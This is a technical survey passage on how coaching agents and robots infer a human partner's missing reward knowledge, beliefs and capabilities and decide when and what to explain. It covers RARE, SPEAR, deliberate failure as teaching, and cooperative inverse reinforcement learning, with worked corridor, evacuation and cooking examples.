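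The last kind of user, who forgets the object as soon as it is out of sight, is the most difficult for a reward coach. Someone who doesn't know that the object indicates the rewarded arm would also have no reason to look at it, and would also guess. Explaining the reward would help that person but not the user who forgets.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) infers a different hidden variable, where a person thinks the objects in a house are, without using the person's choices. A robot follows the person, estimates their path and the direction they are facing, and works out which objects they could have seen. It assumes the person believes that any other object is still where they last knew it to be. The robot starts with a map of the house, and the method assumes that the person notices everything in view.

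In the main simulated test, someone moves most of the objects while the householder is out. The householder then walks through the house for about a minute with the robot following. The robot estimates where the householder believes each object is, and its estimates were off by about 0.36 metres on average. Giving it perfect object detection and tracking made no real difference, so its cameras weren't the main source of error. The method assumes that the householder notices everything in view. This was true of the simulated householder, but a real one would overlook things. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

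Evidence about what the partner has seen helps a coaching agent because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the reward. Suppose the corridor partner has had a clear view of the open right-hand side, and that a view like this is ten times less likely if the partner thinks that side is blocked than otherwise. Adding this evidence to the two left steps raises the probability that the partner doesn't know about the reward of 100 from 0.56 to 0.91.

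### Knowing what to do but not being able to

A partner in a wheelchair might know about the 100 and know that the only obstacle is a step up into cell 4. They would go left for the 10, and neither telling them about the reward nor correctly describing the corridor would change that. The agent's best response is to fetch the 100 itself, if it can.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) models a partner's capabilities as a list of hidden true-or-false variables, much like comprehension features. If the partner lacks a capability that an action requires, the action leaves the state unchanged. Both sides know the goal and the reward, and the partner's capabilities stay the same across tasks.

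After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists of its partner's capabilities and plans the task for itself and its partner under each one. It keeps the lists whose plans are similar enough to what happened, and uses them to estimate how likely the partner is to have each capability.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the agent's estimate was almost perfect after five tasks. A simulated version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, with ten capabilities, was harder. The agent assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner as its estimates improved, but for two of the three partner types it barely improved at matching the partner's plan. There are many equally good ways to make a salad, so knowing what a partner can do doesn't tell the agent which one they will choose.

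This caused more trouble with real people. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games of *Overcooked* by 15 people, who played with different restrictions on what they could do. The original method compared each game with a single plan for each list of capabilities and often found nothing similar enough to learn from. A second version compared it with up to 50 different plans, and did better for all three sets of restrictions:

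| The player could not … | Error with a single plan | Error with many plans |
|---|---|---|
| handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| cut or deliver food | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| handle plates or deliver food | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The error appears to be the share of the ten capabilities that the estimate gets wrong. If so, the improved results are still modest. A player who can't handle any of the three vegetables lacks three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed everyone could do everything would have an error of 0.30.

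Even so, the improvement is a reason to give each knowledge state in a reward coach several policies instead of one.

### Several causes at once

Each of these methods makes one kind of error hidden and fixes the others by assumption. A real partner can have more than one problem, and the agent could put them all into its hidden state. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out joint inference of this kind for a person's goal and their beliefs about the world. In the corridor, let k be the knowledge state and let w record whether the partner thinks the right side is blocked. If the two are independent at the start, then

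P(k, w | moves) ∝ P(k) × P(w) × Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, k, w)

where the product runs over the partner's moves. This gives eight combinations instead of five. A partner who knows only about the 100 and thinks the way to it is blocked, for example, has no reason to prefer either direction.

| Knowledge state | Two left steps, thinks the right side is open | Two left steps, thinks it is blocked |
|---|---|---|
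| (0,0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If all eight hypotheses start out equally likely, the agent ends up assigning a probability of about 0.33 to each of three explanations: the partner doesn't know about the reward of 100, the partner thinks the way is blocked, or both. Announcing the reward would be enough only in the first case. The list of five hypotheses left out the case with both problems, in which the agent could correct either mistake alone and see no change in the partner's behaviour.

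To tell the explanations apart, the agent needs a situation in which they predict different moves. It can ask the partner where they would go if both directions were certainly open. A partner in (1,0) would probably choose left, while one in (1,1) who thinks the right side is blocked would probably choose right. The question also doesn't reveal the 100. Closing the left-hand end wouldn't separate the two cases, because neither partner would then know of a reward they could reach.

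The agent could also put a reward of 50 in cell 4 and point it out to the partner. If the partner still goes left, they probably think they can't reach that cell. The agent is then using a known reward to learn about the other cause of error, as Reddy and colleagues did with their training tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes other studies that used known rewards this way.

Working in stages like this seems much easier than inferring everything together. Reddy and colleagues first learned a simulated user's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, and could then infer the user's reward accurately on a new task. An algorithm that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage method. They report that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the correct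 beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

Some ambiguity also remains whichever tasks the observer chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't uniquely determine a person's reward and way of planning, even if the observer sees them act in every environment. For example, someone who always maximises a reward makes the same choices as someone who always minimises its negative. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people plan or what they want.

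Conversely, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) takes it that someone who knows both a person's behaviour and how they depart from rational planning can deduce what they want. (Even then, partners like (0,1) and (1,1) require more than one environment.)

A coaching agent is in a better position than an observer who starts with nothing, because it knows the true reward. RARE considers only versions of that reward with components missing, which rules out a partner whose reward is the reverse of the true one. RARE also assumes that the partner plans soundly, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. This may be reasonable for someone choosing between two ends of a corridor, but it is much less so for a Sudoku player who has to think several rows ahead. The partner's moves alone can't justify the assumption, so the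 agent needs other evidence, such as the partner's results on practice tasks that both sides understand.

Telling these causes apart is harder if the partner is learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Suppose the corridor partner thought the right side was blocked, but notices that it is open just as the agent announces the 100, and turns round. An agent that considers only missing reward knowledge will conclude that its announcement worked, and may make a similar one the next time somebody walks left.

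## Deciding when to inform the partner and what to say

Suppose the partner in the corridor is about to move, and the agent could interrupt to mention the reward of 100 on the right (component r2). Interrupting takes time and attention, which we count here as a penalty of 40. Its benefit depends on what the partner already knows.

| Knowledge state (r1, r2) | Team earns if the agent says nothing | Team earns if the agent announces r2 | Gain |
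|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 55 on average | 100 | 45 |
| (1,0) | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| (0,1) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agent doesn't know which row applies, so it multiplies each gain by the probability of that knowledge state and adds the results. If all four states are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.25 × 45 + 0.25 × 90 = 33.75. This is less than 40, so the agent should say nothing yet. After one left step, the probabilities of (0,0) and (1,0) are 0.3125 and 0.5625, which raises the expected gain to 64.7, so the agent should now speak.

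(These figures leave out two details. The partner sometimes steps the wrong way, and a partner who knows nothing is more likely to end up on the left after a step in that direction. Including both changes the expected gains to about 32.9 and 62.9, so the decisions stay the same.)

The partner may also fail to understand the announcement. If the partner understands it with probability 0.8, the expected gain after a left step is 51.8, so the agent should still speak. If that probability is below 0.62, the agent should stay silent.

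Telling the partner about the 10 on the left but not the 100 would be worse than saying nothing. It would move a partner from (0,0) to (1,0), where the team earns less on average, and wouldn't help a partner in any other state.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) studies speakers with this kind of choice in a game called signaling bandits. Every action in the game has some relative value, and the speaker can give only partial information about these values. In the older Lewis signaling game, only one action earns a reward, and the speaker has to indicate which one. The corridor is more like a signaling bandit because both ends give some reward, so the agent has to consider which facts would improve the partner's choice.

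### Waiting for better evidence

The comparison so far treats the choice as speaking now or never. A full POMDP planner also considers speaking later. It assigns each belief b the value

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, including the penalty for speaking. The second averages over what the agent might observe next, and b′ is its updated belief after each observation.

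With the four knowledge states equally likely and a cost of 40, speaking at once is worth 33.75 − 40 = −6.25 compared with never speaking. Now suppose the agent waits for one move:

- The partner steps left with probability 0.4. The agent then speaks, for a net gain of 24.7.
- The partner steps right with probability 0.6. Speaking would now gain only 13.1, so the agent stays silent.

The plan of waiting and then deciding is therefore worth 0.4 × 24.7 = 9.9.

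At a cost of 40, the one-step comparison and the planner both favor waiting. At a cost of 30, speaking immediately is worth 3.75, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would interrupt, but the planner favors waiting, which is worth 13.9. Speaking immediately is the better plan only when the cost is below 13.1, because speaking would then be worthwhile whichever way the partner moved.

The agent can also wait too long. After two left steps it would be more confident that the partner doesn't know about the 100, but the partner would already have reached the left-hand end and finished the task. A planner accounts for this by assigning no further reward to anything the agent says in that state.

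The agent could also ask a question before deciding whether to inform the partner. After one left step, the probability that the partner already knows about the 100 is 0.125. Asking could only save the agent the penalty of 40 for informing a partner who already knows, so even a question that perfectly revealed the partner's knowledge would be worth at most 5. If the penalty for asking is more than 5, the agent should inform the partner without asking.

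RARE's POMDP includes both communicative and physical actions, so a policy that solves it makes these comparisons automatically. In the Sudoku game, however, Tabrez and colleagues had the robot learn every solution to the board in advance and interrupt whenever the player was about to make the game impossible to finish. The robot could then decide whether to interrupt based on the move, without being sure why the player had chosen it. This shortcut is sensible when a single misplaced block loses the game.

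### Speaking when expectations differ

*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler rule for timing explanations. In its setting, a player searches a maze for buried treasure while drones fly overhead, take noisy readings and recommend a path. New readings can suddenly change the recommendation, and because the player hasn't seen them, the new path may look like a mistake.

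The drones can justify the change, for example by comparing how many moves each path should take to reach a treasure. Luebbers and colleagues have them do this when

V(J) − C(J) > 0

where V(J) is the value of justification J and C(J) is its cost. The value depends on two kinds of mismatch. D is the absolute difference between the reward the system expects from its recommended path and the reward the person expects from their own. T measures how much the two paths differ:

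T = Σ δ^distance

The sum covers every cell that lies on one path but not the other. The distance is from the partner to that cell, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives nearby differences more weight. In the corridor, with δ = 0.9, T is 3.42 when a partner in the middle expects to go left and the agent recommends going right. If the four differing cells were 10 and 11 cells away instead of one and two, T would be 1.32.

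V(J) is the largest of three numbers: a multiple of D, a multiple of T, and a weighted sum of both. The designer tunes the weights and the cost for each task. The system estimates what the person expects by assuming that they still have the last recommendation in mind.

This rule usually keeps the system silent while its advice stays the same and has it explain itself when the advice changes enough to be confusing. Luebbers and colleagues argue that people lose trust in a system that never justifies surprising advice and stop responding to one that explains itself all the time. Ten graduate students who watched recorded games rated explanations timed by this rule as more useful than explanations every turn or every fourth turn.

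Correcting a mismatch in expectations doesn't always increase reward. Suppose a partner correctly heads for the right-hand end but thinks the reward there is 190. D is then 90, the same as for a partner who knows only about the 10, but correcting the error wouldn't change where this partner goes. However, a rule based only on expected reward would leave out a benefit that matters to Luebbers and colleagues, which is that people are more likely to follow advice they understand.

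*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of an explanation by its effect on decisions and distinguishes three quantities. We can illustrate them with the announcement of r2, assuming the four kinds of partner are equally common.

| Value of the explanation | What it measures | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | the most that using the information could add to performance | 45, compared with choosing an end at random |
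| Human-complementary | how much of that gain people don't already achieve | 33.75 |
| Behavioural | how much giving the explanation actually improves decisions | 27, if 80% of partners understand it |

In the corridor, the agent first calculated the human-complementary value. To find the behavioural value, a researcher has to give people the explanation and see what they do.

### Choosing one missing component

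Once the agent has decided to speak, it has to choose what to explain. RARE's algorithm does this by simulating the rest of the task:

1. Take the policy that is best for the reward the partner seems to have in mind. Follow it from the current state to the end of the task and add up the true reward.
2. Find the policies for every version of the reward that has exactly one more true component than the partner's.
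3. Simulate each of these policies from the current state, again adding up the true reward.
4. Keep the policy with the highest total, provided that it beats the partner's.
5. Fill in a sentence template with the partner's action, the state where it leads to failure, and the component they are missing.

A Sudoku player might hear: "If you place red here, you will fail the task in the second row because of the rule about touching."

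In the corridor, a partner in state (1,0) walks left in the simulation and collects 10. The only policy with one more component is the one for (1,1), which collects 100, so the agent should mention r2. The template doesn't fit this case very well, since it describes failure and the partner is about to earn a reward. Tabrez and colleagues wrote the algorithm for failures at the end of a task and left explanations of other rewards to future work.

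Line 24 of the published algorithm has its assignment backwards. When a policy's total rc beats the best score so far, rπ, the line should store the new score with rπ ← rc, but it is printed as rc ← rπ. The score to beat therefore never rises above the partner's own, and the algorithm keeps the last policy that beats it instead of the best one. Suppose the corridor also had a reward of 50 behind a side door, and the partner knew only about the 10. If the algorithm tried the 100 first and the 50 second, it would recommend mentioning the 50.

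Adding one component at a time can also fail when the line is correct. For example, suppose an evacuee knows about three exits but not about the fires at the nearest two. If the agent tells her only about the fire at the nearest exit, she goes to the second and meets the other fire. If it tells her only about the fire at the second, she still goes to the nearest. Neither message improves the outcome by itself, so the algorithm sends neither, although the two together would send her to the safe exit. An agent could also search pairs of components, but this would require many more simulations.

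The algorithm also starts from a single estimate of the partner's reward. A more careful agent would repeat the simulations for each knowledge state and average the gains, weighted by its belief in each state, as in the table at the start of this section.

### Covering dangerous places with phrases

*Effective Human-Machine Teaming through Communicative Autonomous Agents that Explain, Coach, and Convince* (Tabrez, 2023) gives two reasons for going beyond RARE. Correcting one mistake at a time can be tedious, and RARE's explanations don't account for how the listener thinks about the world. For example, a visitor told of a fire near Conference Room 3 may not know where that is, so a warning that the north half of the building is on fire could be more useful.

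SPEAR, the system for the evacuation task, uses phrases that each describe a region of the map. It starts with an estimate of the partner's reward and simulates the partner's plan several times under the true reward. Whenever the total reward in a simulation falls below a failure threshold, SPEAR adds the state responsible to a list of places to mention. The designer sets this threshold, so a route that is longer than necessary but still safe needn't trigger a warning.

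SPEAR then has to choose phrases that cover every place on the list. Tabrez and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables can only be whole numbers. Let xⱼ be 1 if the message uses phrase j and 0 if it doesn't. SPEAR minimizes

Σⱼ cⱼ xⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ xⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ uᵢⱼ xⱼ ≥ 1 for every place i on the list.

Here cⱼ is the cost of using phrase j, such as its length. The number uᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers place i, and vₖⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers the k-th cell of the route that the agent wants the partner to take. L is a large number, so a warning that covers part of that route gets a heavy penalty.

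For example, suppose two cells in the centre hallway are burning and the safe route runs through six cells elsewhere. If the cost of a phrase is its number of words and L is 1,000, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent describes as on fire | Covers both fires? | Words | Cells of the safe route covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the cell outside Room 3" | no | 5 | 0 | not allowed |
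| "the cell outside Room 3" and "the cell by the stairs" | yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "the centre hallway" | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "the building" | yes | 2 | 6 | 6,002 |

SPEAR picks "the centre hallway". "The building" is shorter, but it would also warn the evacuee away from the safe route.

Sometimes every set of phrases that covers the fires also covers part of the desired route. SPEAR then adds a penalty to the overlapping cells in its own copy of the true reward, works out a new route that avoids them, and looks for a message again. It repeats this until it finds an acceptable message or runs out of solutions. The evacuee may take a slightly longer route because the agent has no phrases precise enough to cover the fires without covering part of the best route.

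#### How fast it runs

When a simple message existed, SPEAR found one within 50 seconds, with nearly 10,000 phrases to choose from. According to Tabrez and colleagues, an earlier exact method by Hayes and Shah took 60 to 120 seconds with ten phrases on similar hardware, and its time grew exponentially. SPEAR took longer when it had to look for alternative routes, but its time still grew roughly linearly with the number of phrases. In one set of maps, adding a phrase occasionally reduced the time because SPEAR then needed fewer attempts to solve the problem.

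The tests showed this linear growth, but the underlying problem, set cover, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The count of 10,000 also includes combinations such as "in the centre hallway and next to a fire extinguisher". Thirteen basic phrases can form 8,191 combinations, so the number of phrases can grow exponentially with the basic vocabulary unless the designer limits the combinations considered.

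Tabrez and colleagues tested the messages in simulated buildings where reaching an exit earned 100, entering a fire lost 100 and each step lost 1. The phrases covered randomly placed regions, to test how well SPEAR worked with language that hadn't been designed for the building. Its messages substantially increased the reward, including in a version where people's intended moves succeeded only 85% of the time.

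#### If the estimate is wrong

SPEAR warns about fires on the route it predicts the partner will take. If an evacuee is heading for a different exit, it may describe fires she would never have met and leave out the one in front of her. It may also mispredict how she will respond to a warning. For example, it might predict that she will leave by the east exit once she hears about the hallway fire, when she doesn't know that the east exit exists. The warning could then rule out the only way out she knows. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that a poor estimate of the person's reward makes the advice worse, and they designed the estimator as a separate part that others can replace.

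In a demonstration with two robots, Sawyer was clearing a table and treating everything on it as rubbish. When Sawyer reached for an energy drink, the other robot, Movo, inferred from that single movement that Sawyer's reward function was missing the penalty for throwing the drink away. Movo told Sawyer that there was a bad reward when the energy drink was in the trash. The robots represented the table differently, so Movo couldn't just send a corrected reward function. Sawyer translated the phrase into its own representation, updated its reward function and made a new plan.

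### When a short message is partly false

"The centre hallway is on fire" is false for every cell of the hallway that isn't burning. SPEAR's objective does not penalize this unless one of those cells lies on the desired route. Tabrez and colleagues present overstatement as a way to give useful advice with a limited vocabulary, and they prefer warnings for the same reason. An agent can keep someone out of a dangerous place even if it describes too large an area, but it has to be much more precise to attract someone to an exit.

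There is a strong case for keeping messages short in a fire. A frightened person who doesn't know the building has little use for a list of coordinates, and listening to one delays their escape. If a shorter message leads the evacuee to take the same safe route, it seems better.

But the false belief may outlast the decision it was meant to improve. Suppose the agent in the corridor turns a partner round by claiming there is a trap at the left-hand end. The team earns 100, just as it would have if the agent had announced the 100 on the right. Before the next game someone removes the 100, and now the best choice is to go left for the 10. The partner will stay away because it still believes in the trap, whereas a partner who had been told the truth could go left. SPEAR plans for a single episode, so its calculation doesn't include this later loss.

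The same problem could arise within one evacuation. If a new fire blocks the safe route, the unburnt part of the hallway may become the best way out, but the evacuee has already ruled it out. She may also look into the hallway, see no flames and ignore the agent's next warning. Anyone who asks her where the fire is will hear the agent's exaggeration as if she had seen the fire herself.

A designer could add a penalty for each safe cell that the message describes as burning. If the phrase "the centre hallway" covers eight such cells and the penalty is 1 per cell, its total rises from 3 to 11, and the two precise phrases have the lower total of 10. If the penalty is only 0.5 per cell, the total for "the centre hallway" is 7, so the overstatement is still preferred. The designer would have to decide how much weight to give accuracy, whereas SPEAR's present objective gives it none.

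The agent could often avoid the conflict by changing the sentence. "Avoid the centre hallway, part of it is on fire" is short and true, and it would keep most people on the same route. SPEAR's phrases can't express this because each one applies the same correction to every cell it covers. Brevity justifies leaving things out, but it is a much weaker reason for saying something false.

### Failing on purpose

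An agent that can't explain a reward may be able to show it. In the table-clearing task of Nikolaidis and colleagues, a robot deliberately tries to lift a bottle that is too heavy, so that the person will see it fail and empty the bottle next time. With the assumed learning rate, α = 0.9, the expected number of objects in the bins over three rounds is:

| What the robot does every round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
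|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| fetches the closest bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| fetches both bottles | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |

Trying to fetch both bottles earns nothing in the first round but is the best plan overall. With only two rounds, the totals would be 4, 3.8 and 3.6, so the robot should stay idle and reveal nothing. Over three rounds, failing on purpose is worthwhile if the learning rate α is above about 0.63. The 73% that Nikolaidis and colleagues observed was still high enough to justify the robot's plan.

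The robot also has to model correctly what the person learns from each failure. If it assumes that any failure can reveal all the payoffs at once, it will fetch the closest bottle in the first round, because this earns 1 instead of 0, and try for both bottles in the next two rounds. It expects a total of 8.56. But if a person who sees the bin fall learns only to move the bin, she still won't empty the bottle in the second round, and the expected total is 4.6.

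Nikolaidis and colleagues consider a robot that can tell whether the person has learned, for example by asking what she would do next time. They prove that once she has learned the payoffs for an action, the robot should spend the rest of the game choosing the best action whose payoffs she knows, rather than teaching her about another action, even one that could earn more. The proof relies on new knowledge being worth more when there are more rounds left to use it. If teaching the other action were worthwhile now, it would have been more worthwhile earlier, so the robot would have started with it.

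This result lets the robot compute its plan in time proportional to the number of actions times the number of rounds. If the robot has to infer what the person has learned from her later moves, the number of states it must consider grows exponentially with the number of actions. The result also relies on the person knowing none of the payoffs at the start. If she already knows what to do when the robot fetches the closest bottle, that action earns 30 over ten rounds. Teaching her about both bottles would earn about 35.6, so the robot should give up the safe reward and accept failure at first.

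If the robot can speak, it gives up a lot of reward by failing in order to communicate. Suppose it could tell the person to empty the bottle before the first round, and she understood with probability 0.9. Trying for both bottles would then earn about 11.6 over three rounds instead of 7.56. Failing would be the better choice only if speaking reduced the reward by more than the equivalent of four objects.

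### Demonstrations, tests and remedial lessons

Lee and colleagues also teach through actions, but their robot demonstrates what it does well. It divides the reward in the delivery task into lessons that first weigh mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three.

Within a lesson, the robot chooses demonstrations that should surprise the person a little. It draws a few widely spread hypotheses from its particle filter, each a possible view of the reward. It works out which route a person with each view would expect, and looks for a demonstration where its own route differs. It also tries to add only one new constraint at a time, because Lee and colleagues want to avoid examples that are too easy or too hard for the learner's current understanding.

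For example, a person who has seen the robot take a two-step detour around mud may think mud is terrible and expect a four-step detour as well. So the next demonstration shows the robot going straight through mud that would take four extra steps to avoid, which puts an upper limit on the penalty. If the filter had already ruled out penalties above four steps, the second demonstration would have been unnecessary.

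After the demonstrations, the robot checks what the person has learned:

1. It gives a diagnostic test, asking the person to predict its route on a map that looks different from the demonstrations and contains more distractions.
2. If the answer is right, it moves on. If it is wrong, the robot immediately shows the correct route.
3. It compares the two routes to find the constraint the person missed, which may not be the one the lesson was about.
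4. It gives another demonstration of that constraint on a visually simple map, followed by a new test on a more complicated one.
5. If the person fails again, it stops giving demonstrations and continues with tests and feedback until they get one right.

The robot updates its particle filter after every demonstration and answer, so a mistake affects which examples it chooses next. The change in step 5 comes from research on the testing effect, the finding that people learn from being tested as well as from studying.

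This procedure uses principles of teaching to order the lessons, choose the maps and decide when to switch to testing, and it ends only when the person answers correctly. It doesn't calculate whether another lesson is worth the person's time. That is reasonable for a training session before the work begins. During a delivery, an agent would also have to weigh the time another test takes against the harm of the mistake it might prevent. A misunderstanding about mud, for example, may not matter if the rest of the route is dry.

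## When both partners have something to learn about the reward

So far the agent has known everything that raises or lowers the reward. If only the person knows the reward, she has to model the robot's understanding to teach it, and the robot has to model her to learn the reward from her actions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models this situation as a game. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a fixed parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person sees θ at the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it gains when she gets coffee, but it doesn't adopt her desire for coffee as its own. The shared reward gives the person a reason to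 teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

### Giving up a little reward to be understood

In one example from the paper, the person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, take the average of those values, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values both about equally.

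| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. In general, two staples give a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each gives 51, so one of each is better once θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips above 51/92.

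A person who acted as if she were alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if she were alone, but in this example she can do better by acting differently. The average benefit is small because teaching changes her choice in only 11% of cases. Over all values of θ, the expected total rises from 69.0 to about 69.3.

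The paper also tests teaching in a simulated grid, where the robot watches a person steer and then has to act alone from a random starting point. A person who only wants reward goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A person who wants to teach visits both areas of high reward. The corridor example has a related problem, since someone who knows about both rewards but always walks right never reveals that she knows about the 10. The simulations used 500 random reward functions in each condition, with either three or ten features, and the teaching demonstrations led to significantly lower regret. They worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects perfect choices can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best route.

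### Solving the game

Each player's best choice depends on how the other will interpret or respond to it, which makes the game difficult to solve. The 2016 paper handles this with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. The coordinator gives the robot a single action to take and gives the person a list with one action for every value of θ, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup".

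The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it faces a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of world state s and parameter θ. The paper proves that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ. Games in which both players keep receiving private observations are much harder, because the coordinator's state must include each player's history.

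The number of possible instructions is still a problem. If the person has |Aᴴ| actions, there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| different lists, each of which the coordinator can combine with any robot action. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the lists by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Once the planner has fixed a plan for the robot, including its response to each thing she might do, it can calculate her best action for each θ and ignore the others:

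V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σₛ′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

Here σ is the robot's plan, which begins with action aᴿ, and σ(aᴴ) is the plan it follows after seeing the person do aᴴ. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds the best policy. The method also works for a person who makes mistakes, such as one who follows the noisy-rational rule, if the planner replaces the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions.

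The timing test used a cooking task in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients, each player has three choices per step, including doing nothing.

| Possible recipes | Combinations of instructions in the old method | Time, old method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
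| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

The new method considers only the robot's three actions at each step. With a third ingredient, the old method timed out after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

Being able to solve larger problems let Malik and colleagues study how the players communicate. In one game, the team makes either a sandwich, from one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, from one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because preparing bread might confuse the robot, since the soup needs bread too. Doing nothing doesn't delay the sandwich, which needs only three items, because the two players can each add a portion of bread on the next step.

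In the versions of this task that were tested, teams that used such signals always made the right dish. When the person chose as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her choices on that assumption, the team failed up to half the time.

### If the robot misjudges whether she is teaching

A person might also do nothing because she is still reading the recipe. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues the reward and pedagogic if she chooses actions to inform the robot. They apply the same labels to a robot according to which kind of person it models.

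For example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then it sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, which is a serious mistake if the person just happened to take the pavement.

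Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is the more harmful one in any game with a shared payoff. Writing U for the payoff, with the person listed first:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

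They then used recordings of 60 people moving through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

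One reason may be that people vary. Only 70% of the teaching group fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. Variation can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one.

A model that predicts people's demonstrations better can also be worse at inferring their rewards. Milli and Dragan show this with nine demonstrations of three kinds, three from people with reward A and six from people with reward B:

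| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model that matches these frequencies exactly makes kind 2 equally likely under A and B. A cruder model gives people with reward B a two-thirds chance of kind 2 and a one-third chance of kind 3. It predicts the demonstrations worse, but it gives the nine true rewards a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model. (The paper prints (1/3)(2/3)³ for the cruder model. The exponent should be 2, and the printed value would reverse the result.)

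The cruder model infers the reward better because its error cancels another error in the calculation, which assumes that both rewards are equally common although B occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct starting probabilities, the accurate model would outperform it at inference too. So an agent that improves its model of people should check its other assumptions at the same time.

Malik and colleagues also mismatched the models in simulation, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the team made the right dish.

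| The simulated person | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| teaches, no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| teaches, some mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| doesn't teach, no mistakes | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| doesn't teach, some mistakes | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The person's behaviour mattered far more here than the robot's expectations. In the third row, the robot with the wrong model did slightly better than the one with the correct model. This is probably sampling noise, because a robot that responds optimally to a correct model can't do worse on average than one with a wrong model.

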